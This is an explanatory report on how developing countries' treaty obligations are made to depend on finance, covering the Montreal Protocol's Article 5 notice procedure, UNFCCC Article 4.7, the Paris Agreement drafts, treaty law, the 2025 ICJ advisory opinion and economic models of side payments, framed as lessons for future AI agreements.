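# Making developing-country obligations depend on finance: the ozone and climate treaties and what they imply for AI agreements

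## What a finance condition is and why treaties contain one

A finance condition is a clause or pledge that makes a country's obligation depend on somebody else delivering money or technology. Several environmental treaties make the duties of developing countries depend on support from richer ones in this way. The best-known examples are Article 5(5) of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and Article 4.7 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Many governments have also written similar terms into their own climate plans under the Paris Agreement. Such conditions may have brought poor countries into treaties they would otherwise have ignored, or they may have given those countries a lasting reason not to act. Which effect they had matters for AI too, because an agreement to restrain AI development would also need countries that had little part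 in creating the risk.

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, and a refrigerant that destroys ozone does the same damage whichever country it leaks from. If rich countries stop using a chemical while poor countries take it up, much of the gain disappears. Yet the poor countries did little of the original damage. In the preamble to the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, governments noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, that emissions per person in developing countries were still low, and that these countries' share of the total would grow as they developed.

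Developing countries also had more urgent priorities. In Article 4 of United Nations (1992), the same governments agreed that development and the eradication of poverty come first for these countries. A government with those priorities can judge that it would lose very little by staying outside a treaty. Other governments can pay it to join, threaten it, or try to change its mind. A finance condition combines payment with an advance agreement on what happens to the government's obligation if the money does not arrive.

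### The three treaties

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to cut the production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone. It has 198 Parties, according to the UN count in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). All of them must follow a timetable for each chemical, but developing countries get a later one. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment* (1990), a developing country that consumes less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main substances is an Article 5 Party and may delay its compliance by ten years. It may not exceed that level during the delay, and afterwards it faces firm dates. For CFCs these were a freeze in 1999, a halving by 2005 and a complete end by 2010, according to *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), a report by TEAP, the Protocol's technical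 panel. The London Amendment also introduced the finance condition.

The other Parties pay through the Multilateral Fund. The Parties created it in 1990 and put it into operation in 1991, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Multilateral Fund*. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* requires the Fund to meet all the "agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 Parties, meaning the extra costs of complying that the Fund's governing body has accepted. These include the costs of converting factories, buying patents, training staff and scrapping equipment early.

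Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on that governing body, the Executive Committee, according to the Multilateral Fund's website. The Parties set a budget every three years and divide it among the donors by the United Nations scale of assessments, with no country paying more than 22 per cent. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that donors pledged about $5.1 billion between 1991 and 2025. Over the same period, the Fund approved $4.5 billion in spending and disbursed $3.9 billion. It has supported projects in 144 countries.

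The UNFCCC, which dates from 1992 and came into force in 1994, sets different obligations for different countries (Depledge, *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*, 2019). Every Party must report on its emissions and run programmes to deal with climate change, though each has wide latitude over how much it does. The countries listed in Annex I, which were the members of the OECD (mostly rich economies) and the former communist states of Europe, also agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Only the OECD members, listed separately in Annex II, must provide finance.

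Developed countries cover the full cost of developing countries' reports, but only the "agreed full incremental costs" of other measures. Depledge gives the example of a country that builds renewable power instead of a cheaper coal plant. If, to use invented figures, the coal plant would cost $100 million and a wind farm $130 million, donors would owe the $30 million difference. The phrase is a compromise. Developing countries wanted "full" costs, while donors feared an open-ended commitment and wanted "agreed" ones, so the negotiators kept both words. Article 4.7 then makes the extent to which developing countries carry out their commitments depend on whether developed countries meet theirs.

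Governments adopted the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* in 2015. Each Party, rich or poor, writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and renews it every five years. It must also pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving the plan. Developed countries must provide finance to developing ones, and the Agreement encourages other countries to contribute voluntarily. Governments themselves mark part of an NDC as conditional, meaning they will carry it out only with outside support; the Agreement does not divide NDCs this way.

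Unlike the ozone treaty, the Paris Agreement does not fix what each donor owes. Donors have instead worked towards collective goals. According to a March 2026 briefing by Climate Funds Update, developed countries reached their goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance in 2022, two years late. In 2024, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. The United States stopped all its climate finance in 2025.

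### Conditions on the duty and conditions on the money

People use "conditionality" for two opposite arrangements. Article 4.7 is a finance condition, under which what developing countries do depends on what developed countries have paid. Under a performance condition, the recipient gets the money only if it complies or reports. For example, the Paris Agreement provides for results-based payments to developing countries that reduce deforestation. A finance condition protects the recipient if the donor does not pay, while a performance condition protects the donor if the recipient takes the money and does nothing.

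The ozone regime has both kinds of condition. Article 5(5) links developing countries' obligations to finance, and the Fund makes that finance depend on results. In a booklet on its own history, the Multilateral Fund (2014) describes performance-based financing with independent verification and penalties for countries that miss their targets. Anyone who credits the Protocol's record to "conditionality" therefore has to specify which kind they mean. If a country met its targets because its next payment depended on them, that is evidence for the performance condition but little evidence about Article 5(5).

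### Three readings of the finance condition

On one reading, the condition is something developing countries get in return for joining. A government with little to gain from a treaty signs because joining brings money, and the condition assures it that it will not have to cover the full cost itself if donors lose interest. That assurance could matter a good deal, since the duties run for decades and donors to the ozone fund commit money for three years at a time. The negotiators in London plainly had something like this in mind. They acknowledged in the preamble that developing countries needed additional funds, that the amount was predictable, and that it could make a substantial difference.

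IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) comes close to the same view, attributing the Protocol's success in large part to the Fund. IGSD is an advocacy institute and published the report shortly before governments were to decide the Fund's next budget, so it had a reason to emphasize the Fund's importance. The report's argument is also about the money and does not establish whether the clause added anything.

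Others see a finance condition as a standing excuse for not acting, because nobody can show that the condition has been met. The structure of the climate clause supports this reading. Developed countries promised "new and additional" resources, but governments have never agreed on a definition of climate finance, and Climate Funds Update points out that existing aid statistics cannot separate it cleanly from ordinary development aid. Depledge notes that the calculation of incremental costs is also open to dispute, and that developing countries have complained of inadequate and unpredictable funding throughout the climate talks.

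A government that would rather not act can therefore always point to a gap in funding. The gap may well exist, and the government need not be acting in bad faith. But if recipients will cite a shortfall however much donors give, donors achieve very little by paying more.

A third view is that the condition allocates responsibility fairly, whatever its effect on behaviour. Climate Funds Update sets out the two principles behind it. The polluter should pay, in proportion to past and present emissions, and each country should contribute according to its wealth and stage of development. The briefing acknowledges that governments have not agreed on the year from which to count emissions, and that a country's capacity to pay changes over time. But on these principles, climate finance is quite different from aid, and a poor country that does not act when the money fails to arrive is declining to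 pay a bill that other countries owe.

Someone who holds this view can admit that the clause has slowed action and still defend it. A critic might answer that poor countries are often the most exposed to the damage, so a fair division of costs could leave them worse off if less gets done as a result.

It can be hard to tell from a single case whether a finance condition is the price of a country's joining or a matter of fairness. Turkey belonged to the OECD in 1992, so the UNFCCC listed it among the countries that had to pay. Depledge recounts that Turkey refused to join, arguing that it was at an earlier stage of development than the others and had lower emissions, both historically and per person. In 2001 the other governments agreed to take it off the list, and it joined. Both its refusal and its decision to join after the change fit either reading.

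### What each reading would lead one to expect

The readings imply different behavior by governments. The table shows what we would expect to see if each reading were the main explanation for finance conditions.

| What to look at | Price of participation | Standing excuse | Fair allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins, and when | Countries hold back until funding is on offer, then join | Countries join readily, because joining commits them to little | No set pattern of joining; disputes centre on who counts as a payer |
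| Obligations after a payment shortfall | Countries suspend their duties when money is missing and resume when it comes | Countries cite shortfalls all the time, even after large payments | Countries claim the missing money as a debt, even if they have complied |
| What donors pay | More, because a shortfall would cost them compliance that they want | No more than before, because payment never settles the matter | Claims on donors follow past emissions and wealth |
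| Action without the money | Little, where action is costly | Little, even where action is cheap | Could be anything, since the claim is about who should pay |

None of these tests isolates the effect of the finance condition. The London Amendment combined the condition with the Fund and stricter trade measures against countries outside the treaty, so a wave of ratifications after 1990 cannot by itself show which of them led countries to join. Near-universal membership is also ambiguous. The UNFCCC had 197 Parties by 2019, which is what one would expect whether the condition was a worthwhile concession in return for countries joining or meant that joining required almost nothing of them.

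Suspended obligations are easier to observe in the ozone treaty, because a Party that cannot comply for lack of funding may formally notify the Secretariat. If countries were relying on the clause, there should be notifications on record from some of them. Article 4.7 has no such procedure, so for the climate treaties the evidence has to come from what negotiators argued and what their governments then did. A country can also miss a target without invoking any clause.

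Donors' contributions to the ozone fund have grown less than its budget, which rose from $240 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026. About $429 million of the later budget was carried over from the previous period, according to TEAP. New contributions came to $526 million, compared with $455 million for 1994–1996, and neither figure is adjusted for inflation. The work it funds has also changed. Article 5 Parties must now finish phasing out one family of refrigerants while starting to cut another, hydrofluorocarbons, which governments added to the treaty in 2016 because they warm the climate.

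The Ozone Secretariat's record of a July 2026 meeting gives estimated funding needs of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027–2029. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that governments approved $695 million in Kigali that November. The number may be an error, since it has the same digits as the previous budget of $965 million. If it is correct, those three years could be a new shortfall to study.

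Action without the money is perhaps the hardest case to interpret. Some measures pay for themselves, as governments recognised in the UNFCCC's preamble, and a country that builds solar plants because they are the cheapest source of power has not shown that it would act at a loss. The useful cases are those where action was expensive and the support did not come. Even then, the labels can mislead, because each government decides what goes into the conditional part of its NDC and may include measures it intended to take anyway, in the hope that somebody else will pay for them.

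## What the treaty texts and drafts say

The Montreal Protocol and the UNFCCC each state their finance condition in a single sentence, but only the Montreal Protocol attaches a procedure to it. The four paragraphs that follow its condition assign the job of deciding whether the money was adequate.

### How the ozone clause works

The sentence is paragraph 5 of *Article 5*, in the text now in force published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Under it, a developing country's capacity to meet the limits on each chemical and its actual implementation of them both "will depend upon the effective implementation" of financial cooperation under Article 10 and technology transfer under Article 10A. Article 5 does not define "effective implementation", so a government could argue that the condition was not met because the Fund paid too late, or because a patent owner refused to sell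 a licence even though the Fund paid on time.

When governments adopted the sentence in UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990), it applied to CFCs, halons (used in fire extinguishers) and two solvents. It has no expiry date, and governments have since extended it to the chemicals they added to the treaty later, including hydrofluorocarbons, for which the last scheduled cut for some developing countries comes in 2047.

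Paragraph 6 allows an Article 5 Party to notify the Secretariat in writing, at any time, that it cannot carry out some or all of its obligations. The Party must state that it has taken "all practicable steps" and still cannot comply because finance or technology transfer has been inadequate. Poverty alone is not a ground, and neither is the cost of complying if the Fund has covered it. The paragraph sets no standard of proof and requires no particular documents.

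The Secretariat cannot reject a notice. It must send a copy to all the other Parties "forthwith". The Parties must then consider the notice at their next Meeting, "giving due recognition to paragraph 5", and decide on appropriate action. The text does not list the possible actions.

Paragraph 7 bars anyone from invoking the non-compliance procedure against the country between the notice and the Meeting, or during any further period the Meeting agrees to. Under that procedure, the Parties can offer help, issue a caution or suspend a country's rights under the treaty. Paragraph 7 does not change the limits on consumption.

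Paragraph 8 required the Parties to review the position of developing countries by 1995, including whether finance and technology were reaching them, and to revise their timetables if necessary. The outcome is now in paragraph 8 bis. Developing countries kept a ten-year delay measured from the timetable governments agreed in London in 1990, even though richer countries had sped up their own phase-outs in 1992. The review covered developing countries as a group, so no single country had to show that it had been short of money.

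Under paragraph 9, the Meeting decides on notices by the voting rule that governs the Fund. The Ozone Secretariat's text of Article 10 requires consensus if possible, and otherwise two-thirds of the Parties present and voting, including a majority of the Article 5 Parties and a majority of the others. The London Amendment introduced the same double majority for changes to the timetables. Before that, a majority for such changes had to represent at least half of the Parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the largest users.

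### One notice from filing to decision

Suppose a country of 10 million people used an average of 1,000 tonnes of CFCs a year from 1995 to 1997. Its baseline is the lower of that average and 0.3 kilograms per person, which would be 3,000 tonnes. The baseline is therefore 1,000 tonnes, and from 2005 the country may use half of that, 500 tonnes a year.

Two refrigerator factories use 300 tonnes each. The Fund has agreed to pay for converting both, but donors are behind with their contributions and only one grant has arrived. The government expects the country to use 700 tonnes in 2005, 200 more than allowed.

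In March 2004 the country files a notice describing the import licences it has introduced and the factory it has converted, and identifying the missing grant. It can file before it has broken the limit. The Secretariat circulates the notice, and nobody can start the non-compliance procedure against it before the Parties meet in November.

At the Meeting, one donor objects that the government could have taxed CFC imports and therefore has not taken all practicable steps. Others accept the notice. They propose that the Fund release the second grant and that the protection continue until the end of 2006.

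If 120 Parties vote, of which 80 are developing countries (Article 5 Parties) and 40 are not, the proposal needs 80 votes, including at least 41 from the first group and 21 from the second. If all 80 developing countries and 15 of the others support it, it gets 95 votes, more than the required two-thirds, but it fails because 15 is not a majority of 40.

The country's protection lasted until the Meeting, and extending it required a decision that the Meeting did not make. On the more natural reading, the protection has therefore ended, and the Implementation Committee can take up the case once the country reports its 700 tonnes. The government could argue that the protection should continue until a Meeting decides, because paragraph 6 obliges the Parties to decide. But then the treaty would have had little need to provide for a "further period".

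The donors, for their part, would need a majority of the Article 5 Parties to adopt a decision that the finance had been adequate. If neither side gets its decision, the country remains bound by its limit and open to the non-compliance procedure, with no ruling on whether the finance was adequate. A government with a weak case has some reason not to file, because filing would draw attention to its own shortfall and gain it only a few months of protection.

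If the proposal had passed, the country would have been safe from the procedure through 2006. It would still have been 200 tonnes over its limit in 2005, unless the Parties had also changed the timetable.

### The draft of 28 June 1990

The Parties met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990. The day before they adopted the amendment, UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, still had two unresolved choices of wording in paragraph 5. UNEP's *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990) shows them in square brackets, which usually mark wording that negotiators have not agreed. One choice was between the "capability to fulfill" the obligations and the "fulfillment of" them. The other was whether this would "be subject to" or "depend upon" finance and technology transfer.

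In the mildest combination, a country's capability would depend upon finance. Hardly anyone could object to that, since a poor country can do more with help than without it. In the strongest, fulfilment would be subject to finance, which is how a lawyer might draft a condition excusing a country from performing if it has not received the money.

The adopted text is a compromise. Governments chose "depend upon" and kept both options from the other choice in modified form, so the sentence covers both "developing the capacity to fulfil" the obligations and "their implementation". Developing countries gained a link between finance and what they actually do, which "capability" alone would not have given them. Donors avoided "be subject to", which would have been the best textual basis for arguing that the obligations lapse automatically when money is short. These gains are inferred from the interests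 that each phrase served.

The notice and the temporary protection were already in the draft without brackets, and they changed very little. Under the draft, a notice went to the next "regular" Meeting. The final text omits "regular", so the Parties could presumably deal with an urgent case at a special session.

The review provision changed more. The draft allowed a review in any year before the controls began to apply to developing countries, and the review would cover the "availability" of finance and technology. The adopted version required it by 1995 and referred to the "effective implementation" of both. This guaranteed developing countries a review at least four years before their first CFC limit. It also broadened the test, because money can be available without reaching the factory that needs it.

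UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) helps to explain why developing countries wanted these assurances. Several told the meeting that they would need more help to meet the deadlines, and one called the offers made so far inadequate. A country that had not yet joined pointed out that the financial arrangements covered only 1991 to 1993 and that agreement on technology was not assured. Several delegations also asked for finance "without conditionality", so they wanted their obligations to depend on finance without the finance depending on their performance.

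A major prospective donor accepted the programme on the understanding that it would not be a precedent for other negotiations. The Parties adopted the amendment by consensus on 29 June. India's representative then told them that the original Protocol had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns.

### The climate clause and its relatives

Less than two years later, governments put a similar sentence into the climate convention (UNFCCC). Depledge notes that the convention's negotiators followed the ozone treaty on some points and deliberately departed from it on others. Here they kept the dependence on finance and technology but left out everything that follows it in Article 5 of the ozone treaty.

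Under Article 4.7, the extent to which developing countries "will effectively implement their commitments" depends on how effectively developed countries implement theirs on finance and technology. A developing country does not have to give notice or show that it has taken all practicable steps. The article names no one to decide whether developed countries have done enough and sets no date for settling or reviewing the question.

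The provision also gives developing countries a second ground for doing less, because the extent of implementation "will take fully into account" that economic and social development and the eradication of poverty are their first and overriding priorities. Donors cannot remove this ground by paying what they promised. A government could still argue that a climate measure would divert officials or electricity from more urgent needs.

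The effect of a partial shortfall is also unclear. If donors provide 60 per cent of the money, "the extent to which" might be read to mean that a developing country owes 60 per cent of the effort. But its general commitments under Article 4.1 leave it so much latitude that there is no total from which to calculate 60 per cent. In the ozone example, by contrast, the country was clearly 200 tonnes over its limit.

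Two other environmental treaties contain the climate clause's two grounds in almost the same words: the Convention on Biological Diversity, also from 1992, in Article 20.4, and the 2001 Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals such as DDT, in Article 13.4. The Stockholm article adds technical assistance to finance and technology. It also qualifies the second ground by requiring the Parties to give due consideration to protecting human health and the environment when they take development priorities into account. Neither article provides for a notice or names a body to decide.

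The question is also open in the negotiations for a treaty on plastic pollution. Governments ended their August 2025 session in Geneva without an agreed text, and they disagreed about finance, among other subjects.

### How the clause dropped out of the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement has no equivalent of Article 4.7, but its drafts did until a few days before governments adopted it. The 9 December version of the UNFCCC's *Draft Paris Outcome* (2015) includes the first half of Article 4.7 as an option in both a general article on what all Parties would do and the article on cutting emissions. A milder option would have made developing countries' efforts depend on "the extent of support they receive". Another would have required developed countries to carry out their own targets "without any conditions".

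The second version of the UNFCCC's *Draft Paris Outcome* (2015), released the next evening, dropped the near-copy of Article 4.7 from both articles. One option still used the word "depend", but it made only the *ambition* of developing countries' contributions depend on support. Under the competing option, more support "will allow for higher ambition in their actions".

The final Agreement uses the second formula. Article 4.5 provides that developing countries shall receive support, and it recognises that more support will allow them to be more ambitious. Article 3 recognises the need to support them so that they can implement the Agreement effectively. Article 9 requires developed countries to provide finance in continuation of their existing obligations under the UNFCCC. None of these provisions makes a developing country's duty to prepare a climate plan, or to pursue measures to achieve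 it, conditional on receiving finance.

Governments could still set conditions in their own NDCs. A country can promise to cut emissions by 10 per cent on its own and by 30 per cent with outside support, and it can describe that support as precisely or as vaguely as it likes. This moved the finance condition from one sentence that applied to all developing countries into many separate documents. The condition in an NDC also helps define what the country has promised, whereas under Article 4.7 it qualifies commitments that already exist.

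Article 4.7 of the UNFCCC remains in force because the Paris Agreement did not replace the convention. A developing country can still cite it for its commitments under the convention. It is harder to see how the country could use the clause to avoid a duty that exists only under the Paris Agreement, whose negotiators considered the same wording and left it out.

### A condition, a defence or a statement of fact

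Lawyers can read these sentences in at least three ways. As a condition, they mean that a developing country has no duty, or only part of one, until the support arrives. As a defence, they mean that the duty always applies, but a country is excused if it can show that lack of support caused its failure. They might also be a statement of fact, in which governments only acknowledged that poor countries would do less without help.

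The practical difference between a true condition and a defence is mostly who bears the burden of proof. Under a true condition, anyone who complains about a developing country must first show that the support was adequate, whereas under a defence the country must show that it was not. A true condition is therefore more likely to become a standing excuse.

The ozone clause fits the second description best. If the obligations lapsed automatically, a country would not need to file a notice, and paragraph 7 would not need to protect it from the non-compliance procedure. The rejection of "be subject to" also supports this reading. But the Parties must give the clause "due recognition" when they decide how to respond to a notice, so it is more than an observation.

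Duval (1999), in *The Future of the Montreal Protocol*, a student article in a law journal, writes that the non-compliance procedure will not apply to a developing country whose failure results from inadequate support. This overstates the protection. Paragraph 7 protects the country until the Meeting, and after that only if enough Parties agree.

Article 4.7 is harder to classify. Its main verb is "will", whereas the binding commitments in Article 4.1 use "shall", which suggests a prediction. A 2009 UNFCCC negotiating text would have had governments "recognize" that implementation depends on finance, a verb normally used for facts. On the other hand, the convention's drafters could have put a statement of fact in the preamble, as they did with the one about past emissions, but they put Article 4.7 among the commitments. Treaty interpreters also generally try to give each provision some effect.

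The most plausible reading is perhaps that Article 4.7 affects how much others can reasonably expect of a developing country but does not cancel its commitments, since "the extent to which" refers to degree. A government that lacks the money to build a national network of emissions monitors can cite the clause as a reason for not building one. It has a much weaker case for publishing no information at all, particularly as developed countries must pay the agreed full cost of its reports.

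### Suspending a treaty because another party broke it

Even if a treaty has no finance condition, a developing country might also rely on the general law of treaties. Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one party's "material breach" can entitle others to suspend the treaty. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

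The country would first have to show that not paying is a breach. Duval reports that the United States argued that contributions to the ozone fund were not a legal obligation. Duval disagrees, and the wording of Article 10 gives her good reason to. It says that contributions from developed countries "shall" finance the Fund, while those from other Parties "shall be encouraged". The phrase "shall be encouraged" would be odd if developed countries were also free to choose whether to pay. But in 1992 the Parties failed to adopt a list of examples of non-compliance that included not paying, mainly because they could not agree on whether the contributions were binding.

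Even if a breach is proven, the remedy suits these treaties badly. A specially affected country may suspend the treaty only between itself and the country in breach. That could work for a trade concession, but a country cannot confine the effects of its CFC emissions to one donor. Suspending the treaty among all the Parties requires the unanimous agreement of every Party except the one in breach.

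If a treaty is one in which a material breach by one party radically changes the position of every party, Article 60 also allows any other party to suspend its own obligations after such a breach. This fits disarmament agreements, where a country may be in danger if it keeps its promise after a rival breaks its own. A single donor's arrears would rarely affect the ozone treaty so drastically, though the collapse of the whole Fund might.

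Duval also considers Article 62, which in rare cases allows a country to withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances. She thinks a failure of finance would qualify, since developing countries accepted the Protocol on the basis of that help and would face a far heavier burden without it. But Article 62 applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and the negotiators in London must have foreseen a shortfall, because they wrote a procedure for it.

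The notice is therefore the more useful instrument, as Duval also concludes for a country that wants to stay in the treaty. A country giving notice has to prove only that the system as a whole did not deliver, not that any particular donor broke the law.

### The 2025 advisory opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry considerable weight in legal argument. The Court found that the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement establish obligations for all parties. Those obligations may differ according to a country's economic situation, past emissions and capabilities.

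This makes it difficult to argue that a developing country has no climate duties until somebody pays. But the Court described many environmental duties as obligations of conduct, under which states must use "all the means at [their] disposal" but do not have to guarantee a result. This standard is close to the "all practicable steps" of the ozone clause. A country with little money has fewer means, so a shortage of finance would reduce what it owes even without Article 4.7.

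The Court also held that the climate treaties do not displace the rest of international law. States have a separate duty under customary law, which binds them without a treaty, to prevent significant harm to the environment. Article 4.7 covers only "commitments under the Convention", so even if it were a true condition and donors had paid nothing, a developing country would be released only from those commitments and would still have the customary duty.

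On finance, developed countries must assist developing ones with both cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, according to the law firm Linklaters' *International Court of Justice advisory opinion finds states have binding legal*. It adds that a state that breaches its climate obligations may have to make full reparation to those it injures. A developing country could therefore treat missing finance as a wrong and seek a remedy, while still carrying out its own duties. But it would have trouble deciding which donor to pursue, because the Paris Agreement does not fix each donor's share.

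The Court gave less support to basing the claim on the polluter-pays principle. It found that the climate treaties do not contain this principle and declined to treat it as part of the applicable law. It did accept equity and "common but differentiated responsibilities" as guides to interpreting the treaties. Lawyers can use these to argue for a generous reading of the duty to provide finance, but neither is an obligation in its own right.

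The table compares the clauses as written. The last row covers the conditions that governments set in their own NDCs.

| Clause | Trigger | Evidence required | Who decides | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, Article 5(5)–(9) | Inadequate finance or technology transfer leaves a country unable to comply | Written notice that it has taken all practicable steps; no set standard of proof | Meeting of the Parties, by consensus or double majority | Protection until the next Meeting, or longer if the Parties agree |
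| UNFCCC, Article 4.7 | Developed countries fall short on finance or technology; development and poverty also count | None specified | Nobody named | No limit |
| Biodiversity Convention, Article 20.4 | Same two grounds | None specified | Nobody named | No limit |
| Stockholm Convention, Article 13.4 | Same grounds, plus technical assistance; health and environment also count | None specified | Nobody named | No limit |
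| Conditional part of an NDC | Whatever support the country asks for | Whatever the country specifies, if anything | In practice, the country itself | Usually until the next NDC, after five years |

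## Theory: when a finance condition helps and when it becomes an excuse

The climate convention names no one to decide whether donors have paid enough. How much this matters depends on what each government stands to gain from paying, acting and breaking its word. Economists have used simple treaty models to study these choices.

### Why payments can enlarge a treaty

A country can refuse to join a treaty or leave one it has joined. The economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) argued that environmental treaties must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving and still benefiting from the others' restraint. His *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) found that for some problems even three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation, while for others 200 can sustain it.

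Paying outsiders to join a treaty achieves very little if all countries are alike. A country that pays another to join is just as tempted to leave as the country it pays, and having to pay adds to its temptation. Payments can achieve more when countries differ, because a country that loses a great deal from pollution can afford to pay one that loses little.

*Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) models whether payments can enlarge an agreement with two types of country. In the model, identical countries can sustain an agreement of at most three members. Payments hardly help if countries differ only in what it costs them to cut emissions. If they differ in the damage they suffer, payments bring in more countries as the difference widens, and one or two badly affected countries make all the payments.

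Barrett had reached a similar conclusion in 2001 with a model of rich and poor countries. Sælen's *Side-payments* (2016) describes criticisms of both results. One economist showed that Barrett's numerical example was not a stable outcome, and another reported errors in the published version of the two-type model.

Sælen therefore ran simulations with data on 141 actors, counting the European Union as one. Each member of a climate "club" spends 1 per cent of its GDP on cutting emissions, and members pay outsiders to join whenever both sides gain. If worldwide cuts are worth at least 2.8 times their cost, the United States alone can start a club that grows to cover 62 per cent of global emissions, with payments of about $54 billion a year. Because countries differ, some clubs succeed at a benefit-cost ratio of only 1.8. If all the actors were identical, the ratio would have to be 34.

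Sælen assumes that everyone keeps their promises, so these figures show what money could achieve in that case. Payments can also backfire if a country that would have joined anyway holds out for money. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge describe an earlier model in which fewer countries join for this reason when payment is possible, though they attribute the result to the model's assumptions about social pressure to join. The risk is smaller when donors know that a country would lose by joining without payment.

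### Why neither side trusts the other

A recipient that is paid first can keep the money and do nothing, while donors that pay only after the recipient acts can enjoy the benefit and keep their money. Sælen cites another economist, Michael Finus, who argues that payments make recipients easier to discipline and donors harder to discipline. A recipient that breaks its word loses future payments, but a donor that does so saves the payments as well as the cost of its own emission cuts.

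Barrett makes the same point about the ozone treaty in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999). In his view, the treaty's payments shifted the problem from getting rich countries to reduce their own emissions to getting them to pay poor countries to reduce theirs. He thinks compensating payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation countries can enforce.

An example with made-up numbers shows when a finance condition can protect the recipient.

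### A worked example

Suppose restraint would cost a recipient country $10 billion and bring benefits worth $4 billion to the recipient and $20 billion to donors. Without payment, the recipient would lose $6 billion, so it would stay out. If donors paid it $8 billion, it would gain $2 billion and they would gain $12 billion. Any payment between $6 billion and $20 billion would leave both sides better off.

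Suppose the recipient joins and only 3 arrives. If its duty to act is fixed, it loses 3 (4 − 10 + 3). A finance condition could instead scale the duty to the money, so that the recipient carries out only three-eighths of the restraint. Its cost is then 3.75 and its benefit 1.5, so with the payment of 3 it gains 0.75.

Under a third possible rule, the recipient owes nothing until the full 8 arrives. The table lists the recipient's result first and the donors' second, assuming the recipient follows the rule and keeps whatever it receives.

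| Money that arrives | Fixed duty | Duty scaled to the money | No duty until all 8 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | −3 / 17 | 0.75 / 4.5 | 3 / −3 |
| 7 | 1 / 13 | 1.75 / 10.5 | 7 / −7 |
| 8 | 2 / 12 | 2 / 12 | 2 / 12 |

If the recipient's duty is fixed, donors do best by paying nothing, at least until the recipient leaves. If the duty scales with finance, they do best by paying in full, because each unit they pay buys restraint worth 2.5 units to them. The finance condition thus protects the recipient and gives donors a reason to pay.

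The all-or-nothing rule is more dangerous because the recipient does best when the payment falls just short, which gives it a strong reason to look for a shortfall. But some kinds of restraint can't be divided into small steps. A country with one large plant can't usefully convert three-eighths of it, the way a country with eight small factories could convert three.

### When nobody can prove that the money was adequate

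This assumes that both sides can see how much money arrived and agree on how much was necessary. Suppose the full 8 arrives but nobody can prove that it was adequate. The recipient gains 2 if it complies, but it keeps all 8 if it claims a shortfall and suspends its duty.

Donors lose 8 in that case, and if they expect this, they will not pay. The two sides then lose a deal worth 14 in total. An honest recipient, which would have complied and gained 2, also loses out because donors cannot distinguish it from one that would have taken the money without complying.

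So the same clause protects a country if delivery can be measured and otherwise gives it a standing excuse. But the measurement does not have to be exact. If the recipient can plausibly claim that it needed 16 rather than 8, its duty shrinks to half, it gains 5, and donors still gain 2. If it can claim to have needed 20, donors only break even, and above 20 they would do better to keep their money.

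In this example, then, the arrangement still works when the claim is up to two and a half times the true need. Somebody has to limit claims, as the Multilateral Fund's governing body does for the ozone treaty. The climate convention as a whole has no body that does this.

### If the payments continue

Repeated payments give the recipient something to lose. Suppose donors pay 8 every year and stop for good if the recipient ever suspends its duty without cause. A recipient that suspends gains 6 this year but loses 2 in every later year. Complying is worthwhile if it values a gain next year at least three-quarters as much as the same gain today. A government facing an election or a debt crisis may well value next year's gain less than that.

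Larger payments make this easier. If donors paid 12 a year, the recipient would gain 6 from complying, and it would only have to value next year's gain half as much as today's. If they paid exactly 6, it would lose nothing by being cut off. This counts against paying a country no more than its net cost of joining, as Sælen assumes donors do, even though that is the cheapest way to get its signature.

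A known end date also weakens the threat to cut off payments. In the last year the recipient has no future payments to lose, so it has no reason to comply, and donors who expect this will not pay. The recipient then has no future payments to lose in the year before either, so the same reasoning applies to that year.

Even without an end date, donors may not carry out the threat. They lose 12 each year without a deal, so a recipient that has just broken its promise can propose a fresh start and expect them to consider it. Barrett argues that punishment in treaties generally has this problem. In theory, patient countries that meet repeatedly can sustain almost any agreement, but if they can renegotiate, three or more of them may be unable to cooperate fully.

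Under a finance condition, donors who punish a recipient by withholding money create the shortfall that the recipient was claiming. Its excuse is valid from then on, and an outsider may have trouble working out who defaulted first.

Paying in instalments reduces what each side can lose. Suppose the recipient does an eighth of the work at a time and donors pay 1 after each part. If donors fail to pay, the recipient stops and loses 0.75 instead of 6. If the recipient fails to do the work, donors lose nothing. This combines a finance condition with a performance condition, and both sides can check small deliveries more easily than a promise that covers decades.

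### If there are several donors

Suppose four donors each receive 5 of the 20 in benefits, and each donor's share under the treaty is 2. If all four pay, each gains 3. Under the scaled duty, though, one donor's 2 buys a quarter of the restraint, which is worth 5 to the donors together but only 1.25 to the donor that paid. Each donor is therefore 0.75 better off not paying, whatever the others do. If all four reason this way, none of them pays.

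If two donors would each gain 10 from full restraint, a payment of 4 buys half the restraint and gains the donor who pays it 5, so both have a reason to pay. The exact cut-off depends on the invented numbers, but Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge also found only one or two buyers in their model.

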